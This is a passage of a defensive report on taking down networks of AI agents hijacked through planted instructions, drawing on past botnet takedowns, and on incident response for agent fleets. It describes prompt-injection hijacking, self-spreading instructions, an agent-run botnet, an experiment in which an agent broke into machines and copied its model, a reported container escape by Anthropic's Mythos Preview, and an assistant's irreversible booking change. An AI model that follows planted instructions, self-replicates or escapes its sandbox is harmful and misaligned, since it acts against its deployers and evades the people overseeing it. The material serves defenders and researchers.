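Those successes depended on bots having something unusual in common, which Agent Commander's central server would have provided. A company with several agents connected to that server could probably have found them in its network records, even if the attacker had given each a different task. Those records would have been much less useful for finding agents that read their orders on a popular site, and a company with only one hijacked agent would have had no group to find.

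Network records may therefore be enough to find a group of agents that share an uncommon destination, but investigators need the agents' logs to confirm that an agent has been following an attacker's orders and to find hijacked agents whose traffic looks normal. They don't have to read every log. If the deployer in the earlier example kept logs for all 20,000 agents but opened only those of the 219 that the detector had flagged, investigators would read about 1% of the logs, but they would miss the one hijacked agent that the detector did not flag.

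## Taking a network of hijacked agents down

A takedown is a coordinated action that cuts a controller off from a botnet. It usually leaves the malicious software on the victims' machines, so defenders combine it with measures to find the victims, clean their machines or catch the controller. Some of these measures need no special legal authority, while others need a court's permission to change software on a stranger's computer.

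### The main measures and their legal basis

In many takedowns, defenders seize the servers or domain names that the bots use to reach their controller. Seizing all of them stops the bots from receiving new orders. US police do this with a court warrant, and companies can file a civil lawsuit. ThreatLocker, a security company, reports that Google's 2025 suit over the BadBox 2.0 botnet accused 25 unidentified people of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a law against organised crime.

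A controller who can move the botnet elsewhere may recover from a seizure. After the closure of McColo, a hosting company that served criminals, spam fell by about two-thirds, then returned to normal as botnets moved to other hosts, according to *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013). The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, regained control of their domain names by bribing a registrar, a company that sells such names.

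Sinkholing redirects the bots to a server that defenders run, which also lets the defenders see which machines are still infected. The Torpig researchers could do this without a court order because they bought domain names that nobody had registered. Defenders need a court order or the registrar's cooperation to redirect a domain name that criminals already own.

In a remote cleanup, defenders disable or remove the malware on victims' machines over the internet. The FBI did this in April 2011 with Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords. According to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* (2011), the FBI seized Coreflood's servers and used replacements to send the bots instructions that disabled the program. Remote cleanup is more intrusive than redirecting traffic because it changes software on computers whose owners have not agreed and may not know.

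Arrests need evidence against a particular person and usually the help of the country where that person is. But they can stop a controller from building another botnet, which technical measures cannot do. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes Pyotr Levashov, whom police arrested in 2017, as the main figure behind the Kelihos botnet and its two predecessors, Storm and Waledac. Arrests did not end Mirai, however, because other criminals already had its source code.

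Notifying victims requires the least authority but a lot of help from others. A sinkhole records only an IP address, and usually only the internet provider can tell which customer was using it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that took part in several of the 2026 takedowns, passes these addresses to internet providers and national response teams. Victims who are warned still have to act on the warning.

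### Why takedowns miss parts of a botnet

Nadji and colleagues built a system called rza to measure how much of a botnet a takedown had reached. It starts with the domain names in the court order and looks up which IP addresses they pointed to in the week before the takedown. It then finds other domain names that pointed to the same addresses and picks out the ones that known malware had contacted or that had a bad reputation.

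The system also runs samples of the malware while simulating the loss of the controller's servers. If a sample contacts many more addresses in a long run than in a short one, it is probably generating domain names or searching for other bots. Defenders need to know this before they seize the main servers, because the seizure achieves little if the bots have another way to find their controller.

To compare what a takedown disabled with what it could have disabled, the researchers used a ratio:

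improvement ratio = median daily lookups of the names rza found ÷ median daily lookups of the names in the takedown

A ratio above 1 suggests that the takedown missed some of the botnet. The researchers applied this to three operations from 2011 and 2012:

| Takedown | Ratio for names that known malware had contacted | Ratio for names with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus | 1.0 | 3.9 |
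| 3322.org | 13.8 | 19.0 |

Nadji and colleagues considered the Kelihos takedown largely successful because it reached nearly all the domain names known from malware. However, the malware also had a peer-to-peer backup, and new versions soon appeared. The 3322.org operation was much less complete. Microsoft took control of every domain name ending in 3322.org and redirected the malicious ones, but names with other endings pointed to the same criminal servers and kept working.

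In the Zeus case, defenders interfered with one another. Microsoft redirected more domain names than the court order listed, and another group's sinkhole lost traffic at the same time. Nadji and colleagues blamed a lack of coordination, since defenders had no central way to tell one another who was sinkholing which names.

The ratios measure lookups rather than victims, and a bad reputation does not prove that a name belongs to a particular botnet. Seizing every name that shares a server with malware would also affect innocent websites. In the Zeus case, the researchers considered only 3% of the names in this widest group likely to be malicious. They called seizing the whole group the "nuclear" option and recommended a narrower list when the harm to others would be too great.

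They also examined 45 botnets active at the time and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. Nobody tested this prediction by carrying out the takedowns. It also depended on botnets using domain names, which hijacked agents may not need if they read their orders on a popular website.

### Peer-to-peer botnets and the end of Sality

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize. Each bot keeps a list of other bots and gets its orders from them, so defenders have to corrupt those lists. *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013), a study of how well such botnets resist attack, divides the work into three steps. Defenders add a machine they control, called a sinkhole, to the bots' lists, remove the real bots, and prevent the bots from switching to a backup channel.

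Rossow and colleagues tested small-scale versions of this on live botnets. Kelihos was easy to disrupt because a bot would accept a whole new list of peers at once. The peer-to-peer version of Zeus was harder, because a bot that had received no update for seven days began trying backup channels, including 1,000 domain names that changed every week. They concluded that sinkholing Zeus would work only temporarily while those backups remained.

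A 2014 takedown also dealt with the backups. CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, says defenders redirected the computed domain names, spread a false list through the peer-to-peer network and disrupted the criminals' own servers in one coordinated operation. The criminals might have regained control through any channel the defenders left alone.

Sality was even harder to take down because its bots gave each other reputation scores, so a newcomer could not easily push a trusted bot off another bot's list. Rossow and colleagues, who called the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing", found a way to disable some list entries, but it did not work on machines behind firewalls.

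Thirteen years later, on 31 August 2026, defenders managed to take over the Sality botnet. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that Sality's bots checked every 40 minutes whether the other bots on their lists were still online. The defenders used these checks to remove real bots from the lists and insert sinkholes. They began with the publicly reachable machines that held the network together. Most of the others were behind firewalls, so the defenders had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole. The Record reports that Tillmann Werner, a CrowdStrike researcher who co-wrote the 2013 study, called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out.

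Sality, an old botnet, spread by attaching itself to other programs. According to CrowdStrike, its operator could not update how the bots communicated without splitting the botnet. Any weakness in how they communicated was therefore permanent. Torpig's owners, by contrast, had escaped a sinkhole by sending their bots a new version of the malware.

The operation cut off more than 15,000 machines. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that Sality infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime, but CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* gives that figure as a count of IP addresses. As with Torpig, the number of machines was probably much lower.

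Rossow and colleagues also considered partitioning, which breaks a botnet into pieces that cannot communicate. Partitioning leaves no sinkhole for the criminals to attack, but it is almost impossible to reverse and gives defenders no list of infected machines. The researchers therefore recommended it only as a last resort.

The same choice could arise with hijacked agents. If a website deletes a page that agents check for orders, the orders stop, but nobody learns which agents were reading it. If the site replaces the page with a harmless one and records the visits, defenders can use those records to look for the victims. This would work less well for agents on a vendor's servers, since thousands of them may share an IP address and only the vendor could tell them apart.

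Defenders who control the source of the orders could, in principle, also tell the agents to delete the planted instruction. Rossow and colleagues cite a 2008 demonstration by other researchers that outsiders could issue commands to the Storm botnet. Coreflood's bots all ran a program that the FBI could study beforehand, but an agent might misunderstand the cleanup order and delete its deployer's files. Defenders would therefore need both legal authority and a great deal of testing.

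### Infections that outlast the controller

The Conficker worm, which began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, shows what can happen after defenders win. Its bots looked for their controller at 250 new domain names a day. In early 2009, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed a working group to register or block every name before the criminals could use it.

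They mostly succeeded, but made small errors twice that March. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the attackers used these errors to update some of the bots to a new version, which tried 50,000 names a day and could also receive updates from other bots. In April, bots with the new version began selling fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it.

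Asghari and colleagues analysed the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014 and found that nearly a million machines were still infected at the end, even though the attackers had abandoned the botnet. The number of infected machines had fallen more slowly than the number of computers running Windows XP, so people seemed to be replacing old computers faster than they were cleaning infected ones.

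Germany, Japan, Australia and several other countries had set up national cleanup centres to find infected machines and have internet providers contact the owners. To test whether the centres had helped, Asghari and colleagues estimated how fast infections grew, peaked and declined in 62 countries. They found no visible effect from the centres. Differences in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries.

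Despite this, notifying victims may still be useful. Staff at the German centre said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened, and some internet providers may have ignored the infections because the botnet was no longer active. But the remaining machines were still vulnerable, and some also had GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, which was active at the time.

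A botnet can keep spreading without a controller. Mozi infected routers and video recorders. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent the bots a program that replaced the malware and shut it down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, monitored the remaining bots for ten months in 2025 and found an average of about 12,500 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. The surviving bots were still infecting new devices through old security flaws.

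Hijacked agents could leave similar remnants. If defenders remove the page that supplies the orders, the instruction to check it may stay in the memories of thousands of agents, and anyone who later gains control of the page's address could use those agents again. Self-spreading instructions like those *AgentWorm* demonstrated would be closer to Mozi, because they could reach new agents after the controller had gone.

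Agents also offer defenders an advantage that Conficker did not. If a vendor stores its agents' memories on its own servers, it may be able to find a known planted instruction and delete it from all of them without waiting for customers to act. For an agent that people install on their own computers, the vendor can only publish a fix. In January 2009, several months after Microsoft released the patch that would have blocked Conficker, a third of Windows machines still lacked it.

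### How quickly controllers recover

Police disrupted Emotet in January 2021, but it returned before the end of that year. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* reports that, as part of an effort to reach victims, Dutch police found a database of stolen email addresses and passwords and investigators sent information to response teams around the world. These steps could help existing victims but could not stop criminals from infecting new machines.

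Recovery can be much faster. After defenders took over the second version of Kelihos in 2012, a very similar botnet replaced it in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). Security companies disagreed about whether the old botnet had survived or the criminals had built a new one, though this made little difference to the victims of its spam.

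Criminals also adapt to takedowns. Defenders twice disrupted Kimwolf, a botnet of Android television boxes, in December 2025. Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* describes a version discovered on 3 February 2026. In response to the takedowns, its developers had added new ways for it to find its controller, including a backup channel. The March 2026 operation against four botnets then seized servers and domain names that Kimwolf was using.

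AI may shorten recovery further. The best evidence is the botnet run through Gemini CLI, a group of eight computers in a dental clinic. Trend Micro reports that the new control server was running after six minutes, but the AI agent could not confirm that all the bots were connected until two hours and 40 minutes after the start. The attacker took a break during that time, and the bots did not all reappear until he shut down the old server.

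This was a planned move, not a recovery from a takedown. Security software had begun to block the old connections, but nobody had seized the server. After a seizure, a controller has to set up a new server and also tell the bots where to find it. Kelihos shows that criminals could rebuild within a day without modern AI. The Gemini case suggests that someone with less skill could now do much of the same work, though on a far smaller scale.

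Trend Micro concludes that takedowns still work but are less effective if attackers can rebuild faster than defenders can respond. It recommends removing the server and blocking the malicious traffic, then watching for attempts to reconnect.

### The takedowns of 2026

The year's major operations relied on different measures:

| Botnet and date | Main measures | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, March | Seizure of domain names and servers, action against suspected operators | Malware on the infected devices |
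| Glassworm, May | Simultaneous disruption of four control channels | Malware on developers' computers |
| Sality, 31 August | Peer-to-peer sinkholing, domain seizures, victim notification | Other malware that Sality had already installed |
| XCPE, announced in November | Legal action against domain names and servers, a ban on the manufacturer | The backdoor in the television boxes |
| Gootloader, announced in November | Remote cleanup of servers, domain seizures, victim notification | Infections on victims' own computers |

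The March operation shows how seizures and arrests can work together. US investigators used warrants to seize domain names and virtual servers, while police in Canada and Germany acted against people they believed ran the botnets. The U.S. Justice Department said the aim was to prevent further infections and limit or end the botnets' ability to attack, but it did not report cleaning the three million devices.

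The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that US authorities seized domain names to take down Sality, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe. Kapko adds that the investigation dated back to 2017 and that officials did not name the operator. The operator may therefore be free to start again, even if they can no longer control the old bots.

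*Google shuts down global botnet running on certified Android devices* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Google responded to XCPE by banning Videostrong and any future subsidiaries from making or selling certified Android devices. Google also took down domain names used by more than a dozen other malicious programs that ran through the backdoor, and said this had disrupted criminals' access to at least ten million more devices from various manufacturers. Police could not have imposed the ban, which makes it harder to sell new infected boxes but does nothing about those already in people's homes.

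Gootloader was the clearest case of remote cleanup. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) says that US authorities and their foreign partners had a court's permission to remove the malware, and did so from more than 100 servers that helped to spread it, including hacked websites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and criminals had used it in ransomware attacks that cost at least 44 US victims about $28.8 million. Shadowserver worked with internet providers to find and notify the owners of infected systems.

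Of these cases, Glassworm is the closest to an attack on agents. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how Glassworm's operators hid malware in add-ons for code editors, including the AI coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, and in more than 300 code repositories. The bots could find their controller through a public blockchain, a file-sharing network or Google Calendar, or contact its servers directly.

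CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four channels at once, because any one left working could have restored the others. Nobody can delete a record from a public blockchain, so the defenders could not rely on an ordinary seizure. Google had faced a similar problem with Glupteba in 2021, when it warned that the operators would probably try to regain control through data stored on the Bitcoin blockchain.

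However, Glassworm's bots were ordinary malicious programs on developers' computers. The attack reached some people through their AI tools, but it did not turn the agents in those tools into bots.

### Who could act against hijacked agents

No one has publicly reported taking down a network of hijacked agents. The table shows what different organisations could do, judging from how agents work and from the botnet cases.

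| Who | What they could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Block a known malicious instruction or suspend accounts | The instruction in the agent's memory, and agents that use other models |
| Agent vendor | Delete planted instructions from memories it stores, disable a tool, publish a fix | Agents on deployers' own computers until they install the fix |
| Add-on registry | Withdraw a malicious add-on | Copies that deployers have already installed |
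| Host of the poisoned content | Remove the page or replace it with a harmless one | The instruction to look for orders, and copies of the content elsewhere |
| Cloud company | Shut down a control server or an infected virtual machine | Agents elsewhere, and the controller's ability to rent another server |
| Police | Seize servers and domain names, make arrests, obtain permission for remote cleanup | Planted instructions, and controllers in countries that do not cooperate |

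The companies in this table can often act under their terms of service without waiting for a court. OpenAI did so when it disabled the attackers' account behind SesameOp, malware that exchanged messages through OpenAI's service. A hijacked agent, however, runs on a victim's account.

The host of the content may have the easiest task if all the agents read one page, but the task becomes harder if someone keeps posting new pages. According to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, administrators of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board deleted about 100 pages a day for several days, while the agents created about 400 a day. No outside attacker controlled these agents, but the case is an example of how automated posting can overwhelm a small site. The company running the agents was in a much better position to stop them.

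An agent vendor could test in advance how a hijacked agent would respond to a takedown, as Nadji and colleagues did with malware. The vendor could run a copy of the agent in a closed environment, block the source of its orders and see where it looked for orders next. The result would be less certain than for an ordinary program because an agent might try something different each time.

If the agents run entirely on one vendor's servers, the vendor could do most of the takedown itself. It could stop the agents from reading the controller's page, remove the planted instruction and tell the affected customers. The Conficker Working Group controlled the worm's domain names but not the infected computers, so it could never finish the cleanup. A vendor would be better placed, provided that it recognises the attack and has permission to examine customers' data.

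### Could model providers switch off the whole network?

Most agents cannot do anything without a model, and a few companies provide the best ones. A provider could therefore stop thousands of hijacked agents without finding the controller or taking over a peer-to-peer network. It might also see the same planted instruction in prompts from many customers and block it for all of them. No single company had that kind of control over the machines infected by Mirai or Conficker.

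This is a good reason to think a large network of hijacked agents would be easier to disrupt than a botnet of the same size. It applies best to agents that use a major provider's model and receive a recognisable instruction. Searching for a known instruction should be easier than detecting any malicious instruction, which automatic filters do poorly. But an agent's memory system may rewrite planted text, so a provider could miss altered versions.

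A model provider cannot cut off agents that run a model on their deployer's own hardware. The same Chinese commentary describes a May 2026 experiment by Palisade, an AI safety research organisation, in which an agent broke into three computers in succession and copied its model to each. This took two hours and 41 minutes. The last copy could run independently, so a provider would have had no account to close. The researchers had instructed the agent to do this on virtual machines, so the experiment does not show that it would work against well-defended computers.

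Few people have the hardware to run a model as capable as the leading commercial ones. The agents that survive a provider's intervention by running on local models may therefore be fewer or less skilled, but they could still forward emails or relay messages. A deployer who switches from a suspended commercial model to a local one might also carry over the planted instruction, because it is stored outside the model.

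Suspending accounts would also harm innocent people. In the earlier example of a detector monitoring 20,000 agents, only 19 of the 219 alerts were for hijacked agents. If a provider suspended every account with an alert, it would cut off service to those 19 victims and to 200 deployers whose agents had never been hijacked. Some of those agents might be handling medical appointments or customers' orders. The Torpig researchers had similar concerns when they chose not to change anything on infected computers.

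A provider could instead block the planted instruction, or temporarily stop a suspect agent from sending data and making payments while still letting it answer questions. Nadji and colleagues similarly advise seizing a narrow list of domain names when a wider seizure would do too much damage. The narrower measure needs better evidence and may leave some hijacked agents working.

Coordinating a takedown would also be slow if the agents used several providers. Suppose a controller has 10,000 agents: 6,000 use one provider, 3,000 use another and 1,000 run local models. If the first provider acts immediately and the second takes a week, the controller has 4,000 agents during that week and 1,000 afterwards. An agent that checks for orders every half hour would check 336 times in that week, and any of those checks could return an order to switch to a new source that defenders do not yet know about.

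Acting together would avoid that gap, but the providers would have to share details of the attack without exposing their customers' private data. They might also need the vendors of several agents and the website that hosts the orders to act at the same time. The Glassworm takedown shows that companies can coordinate this across four channels. But Conficker's working group had to block domain names every day, and two small errors in one month let the attackers regain some of their bots.

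## Incident response for a fleet of agents

Even after a successful takedown, each deployer has to find and clean its own hijacked agents. Many may have to do this without a takedown, because their first sign of trouble is a strange payment or a customer's complaint. This work, called incident response, covers the deployer's whole fleet, meaning all the agents it runs and their accounts, memories and credentials.

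### NIST's model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its incident response guidance, SP 800-61, in April 2025. The revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definitions from US law. An incident is something that endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority. A violation of security policy, or an imminent threat of one, also counts. Incident response means fixing or limiting such violations.

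The definition of an incident applies to agents with little adjustment. An agent opening a poisoned document is only an event, NIST's term for anything observable on a computer system. Once the planted text is in the agent's memory, the deployer has an incident, even if no money has moved yet.

NIST's 2012 incident response guidance described the work as a separate team's job that usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new version spreads the work across the organisation under six headings, called Functions. The last column of the table applies these Functions to agents.

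| Function | Purpose | For an agent fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy and give people authority | Decide who may stop agents |
| Identify | Understand assets and risks | List the agents and what each can access |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | Limit permissions, keep logs, back up memory |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Trace odd actions to the text that caused them |
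| Respond | Contain and remove the attack | Stop agents, revoke credentials, delete planted text |
| Recover | Restore normal operations | Restart clean agents and watch them |

Nelson and colleagues left detailed procedures out of their NIST guidance because these change too often and differ too much between technologies. Deployers therefore learn from it that they must contain an incident, but not how to do so when the malicious part is a sentence in an agent's memory.

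### Guidance for AI systems and agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, tried to fill part of this gap with its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). The guide's steps for attacks on AI systems concentrate on the model. They include isolating exposed system prompts, verifying model files, cleaning training data and replacing keys. The steps for removing an attack do not cover an agent's memory or scheduled tasks, so the guide is a poor fit for hijacked agents, whose models are usually unaltered. A later OWASP guide, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, covers how to design and protect agents, including their identities and access.

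The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives different containment advice for different kinds of system. For a model with memory, it advises responders to reset the memory and isolate the session. For an agent, it advises them to disable its tools and tighten its permissions. Many agents have both memory and tools, so responders would have to combine both sets of measures. Neither set covers scheduled tasks, although Johann Rehberger's attack on the assistant NanoClaw used one to persist.

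On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance on AI agents that it had written with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and four other agencies. The guidance is strongest on preparation, such as keeping a register of agents and building in ways to interrupt them. The agencies also tell organisations to develop and test procedures for recovering from a compromised agent, but leave the content of those procedures to each organisation.

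### Inventory and logs

A hypothetical firm runs 2,000 agents, each with five credentials of its own. On Monday, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in a shared folder, and 60 agents read it. On Thursday, an accounts clerk notices that an agent has named the wrong supplier in a payment summary. What the firm recorded before Monday will largely determine how hard the next few days are.

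The firm first needs a register of its agents and their owners, accounts and permissions. The six agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent not on it. If employees run another 100 agents without approval, and 3% of them read the document, the same rate as the rest, the firm has three more agents that may be hijacked, with 15 credentials that nobody would know to revoke.

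The firm then uses its logs to narrow the search. CoSAI recommends recording the time, the identity behind each action, the prompt, the reply, the tools used and the documents retrieved, among other things. The list of retrieved documents lets the firm go from 2,000 agents to 60.

The full prompts and replies are also useful evidence. CoSAI points out that a model may respond differently to the same input, so investigators cannot rely on rerunning a prompt to learn what an agent did. But OWASP warns that storing prompts and replies is a privacy risk.

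The six agencies warn that long reasoning and repetitive context produce large logs that are hard to search. A small index of which agent read which item would ease the problem. If a firm ran 2,000 agents that each read 1,000 items a day, an index with 200 bytes per entry would grow by 400 megabytes a day. Storing 50 kilobytes of prompt text for each item would take 100 gigabytes a day. The firm could keep the index for a year and the full text for a few weeks. Once it deleted the text, it could still see which agents had read a document, but not what they did with it.

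A hijacked agent might try to delete evidence of what it did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

### Triage

What the clerk found may be an ordinary mistake by the agent. It becomes an incident when the log shows that the supplier's name came from hidden instructions in the document.

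Staff and outsiders may notice a problem before any monitoring system does. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give third parties a way to report incidents. CoSAI describes a case from Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model in which the model escaped its container without being hijacked by an attacker, and a researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email rather than an alert.

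Nelson and colleagues also advise responders to prioritise incidents by how important the affected system is, what data it holds and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than handle them in the order they arrive. If five of the 60 suspect agents can make payments, 15 can email outsiders and 40 can only read internal files, responders should deal with the five that can make payments first.

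RockCyber, a security blog, describes a draft OWASP playbook (version 0.0.0) for incidents involving agents' add-ons. Its provisional targets are one hour to respond to a critical attack in progress and up to a week for a minor problem. A hijacked agent on OpenClaw's default schedule could check for new orders twice within that hour.

### Finding every agent that read the source

The attack may not have worked on every agent that read the document. In tests by Xie and colleagues, attacks succeeded about 42% of the time on average. At that rate, the attacker would have hijacked about 25 of the 60 agents. The firm can't tell in advance which ones, so it has to treat all 60 as compromised until it has checked them.

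The document may also have spread. Agents write summaries, send messages and save notes that other agents read. Responders can trace this in four steps:

1. Find every agent that opened the document or a copy of it.
2. List what those agents wrote or sent afterwards.
3. Find the agents that read any of that material.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no new agents appear.

If the 60 agents' summaries had reached another 25, the firm would have 85 suspects with 425 credentials. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search of other potential targets can let an incident continue there indefinitely. But a trace can grow too wide to be useful. If one suspect contributes to a newsletter that every agent reads, all 2,000 become suspects, and responders have to search for the planted instruction itself. That search could miss copies that an agent has reworded.

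The trace also misses any agent whose reading of the document wasn't logged. If the logs recorded 90% of the times an agent read the document, the firm would find 54 of the 60 agents and miss six, which would still hold 30 working credentials between them.

### Stopping agents without destroying evidence

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containing an attack, but a hijacked agent can keep sending out files while investigators make the copies. Nelson and colleagues recognise the same conflict in ordinary incidents and warn that deliberately delaying containment can be dangerous.

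Pausing an agent can ease the conflict between containing it and preserving evidence. Responders block new turns and tool calls but leave everything else in place, then copy the current prompt, memory, scheduled tasks, add-ons and settings. They should copy the prompt first, because it may not outlast the session. If a hosted product doesn't offer a pause, the deployer could cut off the agent's accounts while asking the vendor to preserve its memory.

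Pausing an agent halfway through a task can cause damage of its own. An agent that stops after sending a payment but before recording it might pay again when it restarts. The six agencies recommend designing agents that fail safely and whose actions people can reverse.

However, some actions cannot be reversed. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. No attacker was involved, but a firm recovering from a hijacking would face the same difficulty, because restoring an agent to an earlier state does not recall the emails it has sent since.

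### The case for an emergency stop

Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, recommends a kill switch that can disable agents immediately. If the 60 agents check for orders every half hour, the controller has 120 chances an hour to give them new instructions. Stopping the agents by hand at five minutes each would take five hours, and those still running would check in about 300 more times during that period. A kill switch could prevent nearly all of those check-ins with a single command.

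The command to stop suspect agents must halt their current and scheduled tasks, along with any other agents they have started. The six agencies note that the people running the system may not be able to see those other agents. Agents must also have no access to the command, or a hijacked one with wide permissions could disable it.

An emergency stop loses work, and it also lets anyone who can trigger it halt the business, including an attacker who steals the right password. An attacker might also plant obviously malicious text in the hope that the firm will panic and shut everything down.

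Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy state who may shut down its systems, and suggest that senior leaders might decide on the most disruptive measures. Under CoSAI's sample plan, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer does it after consulting the legal team. That consultation could take too long in the middle of the night, so a firm could let the responder on duty stop individual suspect agents and require a senior manager's approval to stop the whole fleet.

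### Stop everything, or only the suspects?

The choice depends on how many hijacked agents the firm would miss. Stopping an honest agent costs c per hour, and a hijacked agent that keeps running does h of harm per hour. The cautious assumption is that all 60 readers are hijacked.

With logs that identify 54 of the 60, the firm can stop those 54 straight away. Stopping the rest of the fleet as well would catch the other six but would also halt 1,940 honest agents. This is worthwhile only if:

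6h > 1,940c, or h > 323c

Without logs, the firm has no list of suspects. It must choose between stopping all 2,000 agents and leaving all 60 hijacked ones running, so a full stop is worthwhile if:

60h > 1,940c, or h > 32c

If stopping an honest agent costs $5 an hour, each hijacked agent would have to cause more than about $1,617 of harm an hour to justify stopping agents in the first case, but only about $162 in the second. Better records make it safer to keep most of the fleet working.

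The calculation assumes that harm accrues steadily, but one large transfer can cost more than a week of small thefts. The firm could therefore stop every agent with payment rights and only the suspects among the rest. It could also keep all 2,000 agents running with restricted permissions, so that they could still answer questions but not pay anyone or send files out. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

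### Revoking credentials

With good logs, the firm has 60 × 5 = 300 credentials to revoke. Without them, it has 2,000 × 5 = 10,000. At five minutes each, revoking 300 would take 25 hours of work, and revoking 10,000 would take about 833. A team of ten could finish the smaller job in half a day but would need more than two working weeks for the larger one.

Rehberger recommends automating credential replacement where possible, which would save most of that work. Some services may still stop working until someone gives them the new credential.

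These figures are for a fleet in which no two agents share a credential. If all 2,000 used the same key to a company mailbox, the firm could revoke it in five minutes, but every agent would lose access at once. Giving each agent its own credential means more credentials to manage but a much smaller interruption during an incident.

The six agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends. If four of each agent's five credentials expired within the hour, the firm would have only 60 long-lived ones to revoke, or 2,000 if it had no logs. But a hijacked agent that is still running could request new credentials, so the firm has to stop the suspected agents before relying on expiry.

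Responders should also look for new access that the hijacked agent created. It may have opened an account, shared a folder with an outsider or given itself new permissions. A list of the agent's original credentials would not include any of this. The agencies recommend logging changes to identities and privileges, which would help responders find these changes.

### Keeping or wiping memory

If a poisoned document has hijacked a firm's agents, the firm has to remove the document before cleaning the agents, or they may read it again. The firm then has to decide what to do with the agents' memories.

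In CoSAI's sample procedure for memory attacks, responders isolate the session, examine suspicious entries alongside earlier harmless ones, and delete or relabel the malicious ones. If the attack has affected how the agent plans its work, they reset or retrain the agent. Deleting only selected entries keeps the useful ones, but it may leave rewritten copies of the planted text, which Yang and colleagues found were common.

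Wiping the whole memory removes those copies too, but an assistant that has spent six months learning how customers like to be served would have to start again. The memory is also evidence, so investigators need a copy before anyone wipes it. They have to store the copy where no agent can read it, because it still contains the attacker's instructions.

Restoring an earlier backup is a middle option. If the firm restores Sunday's memory, the agents lose only what they learned from Monday to Thursday. But if investigators wrongly conclude that the document arrived on Tuesday and restore Monday night's backup, they may put the planted instruction back. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them.

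The best choice may differ between agents. A firm loses little by wiping the memory of an agent that only sorts incoming invoices, but for a long-serving sales assistant, checking a backup may be worth the effort.

Responders need to check scheduled tasks separately. They can compare each agent's current schedule, settings and add-ons with a copy from before the attack and ask the agent's owner about any differences. Rehberger recommends monitoring settings and add-ons for unexpected changes, which would help responders find them sooner.

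### Rebuilding and checking for return

Nelson and colleagues list several ways to restore a system, including rebuilding it, replacing altered files and installing missing updates. They also advise checking restored systems for signs of compromise before putting them back into use.

Some of the usual checks would miss a planted instruction. The six agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. A hijacked agent could pass this test, because the attacker may have changed its memory but not its code. OWASP recommends validating the restored model, but the attacker may not have changed the model either.

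The firm therefore needs to test how each agent behaves. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before returning a system to service. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted memories mostly reappear when an agent works on a related subject, so the firm should test its agents on tasks involving suppliers and payments.

Passing one test is weak evidence that an agent is clean, because a planted instruction does not take effect every time. If it affected 5% of tasks, an agent would have to complete 59 tasks normally before the chance of missing the instruction fell below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%). Testing all 60 agents this way would take 3,540 tasks. If the firm relied on normal use instead, an agent that works every half hour would reach 59 tasks in about 30 hours, but an assistant that someone uses twice a week would take more than six months.

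Restarting agents gradually limits the damage if the cleanup missed a malicious instruction. CoSAI recommends restoring services in phases and monitoring them more closely than usual. The firm could start with the 40 agents that only read internal files and end with the five that have payment rights.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

Researchers have tested some of the individual steps of incident response, mostly those that involve an agent's memory. For much of the rest, deployers have to rely on expert advice and experience with ordinary computers.

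| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Registering agents and logging what they read | Recommended by the six agencies and CoSAI |
| Emergency stop | Recommended by Rehberger, who does not report testing one |
| Revoking credentials | OpenAI disabled a key that attackers were using in SesameOp, but that was ordinary malware |
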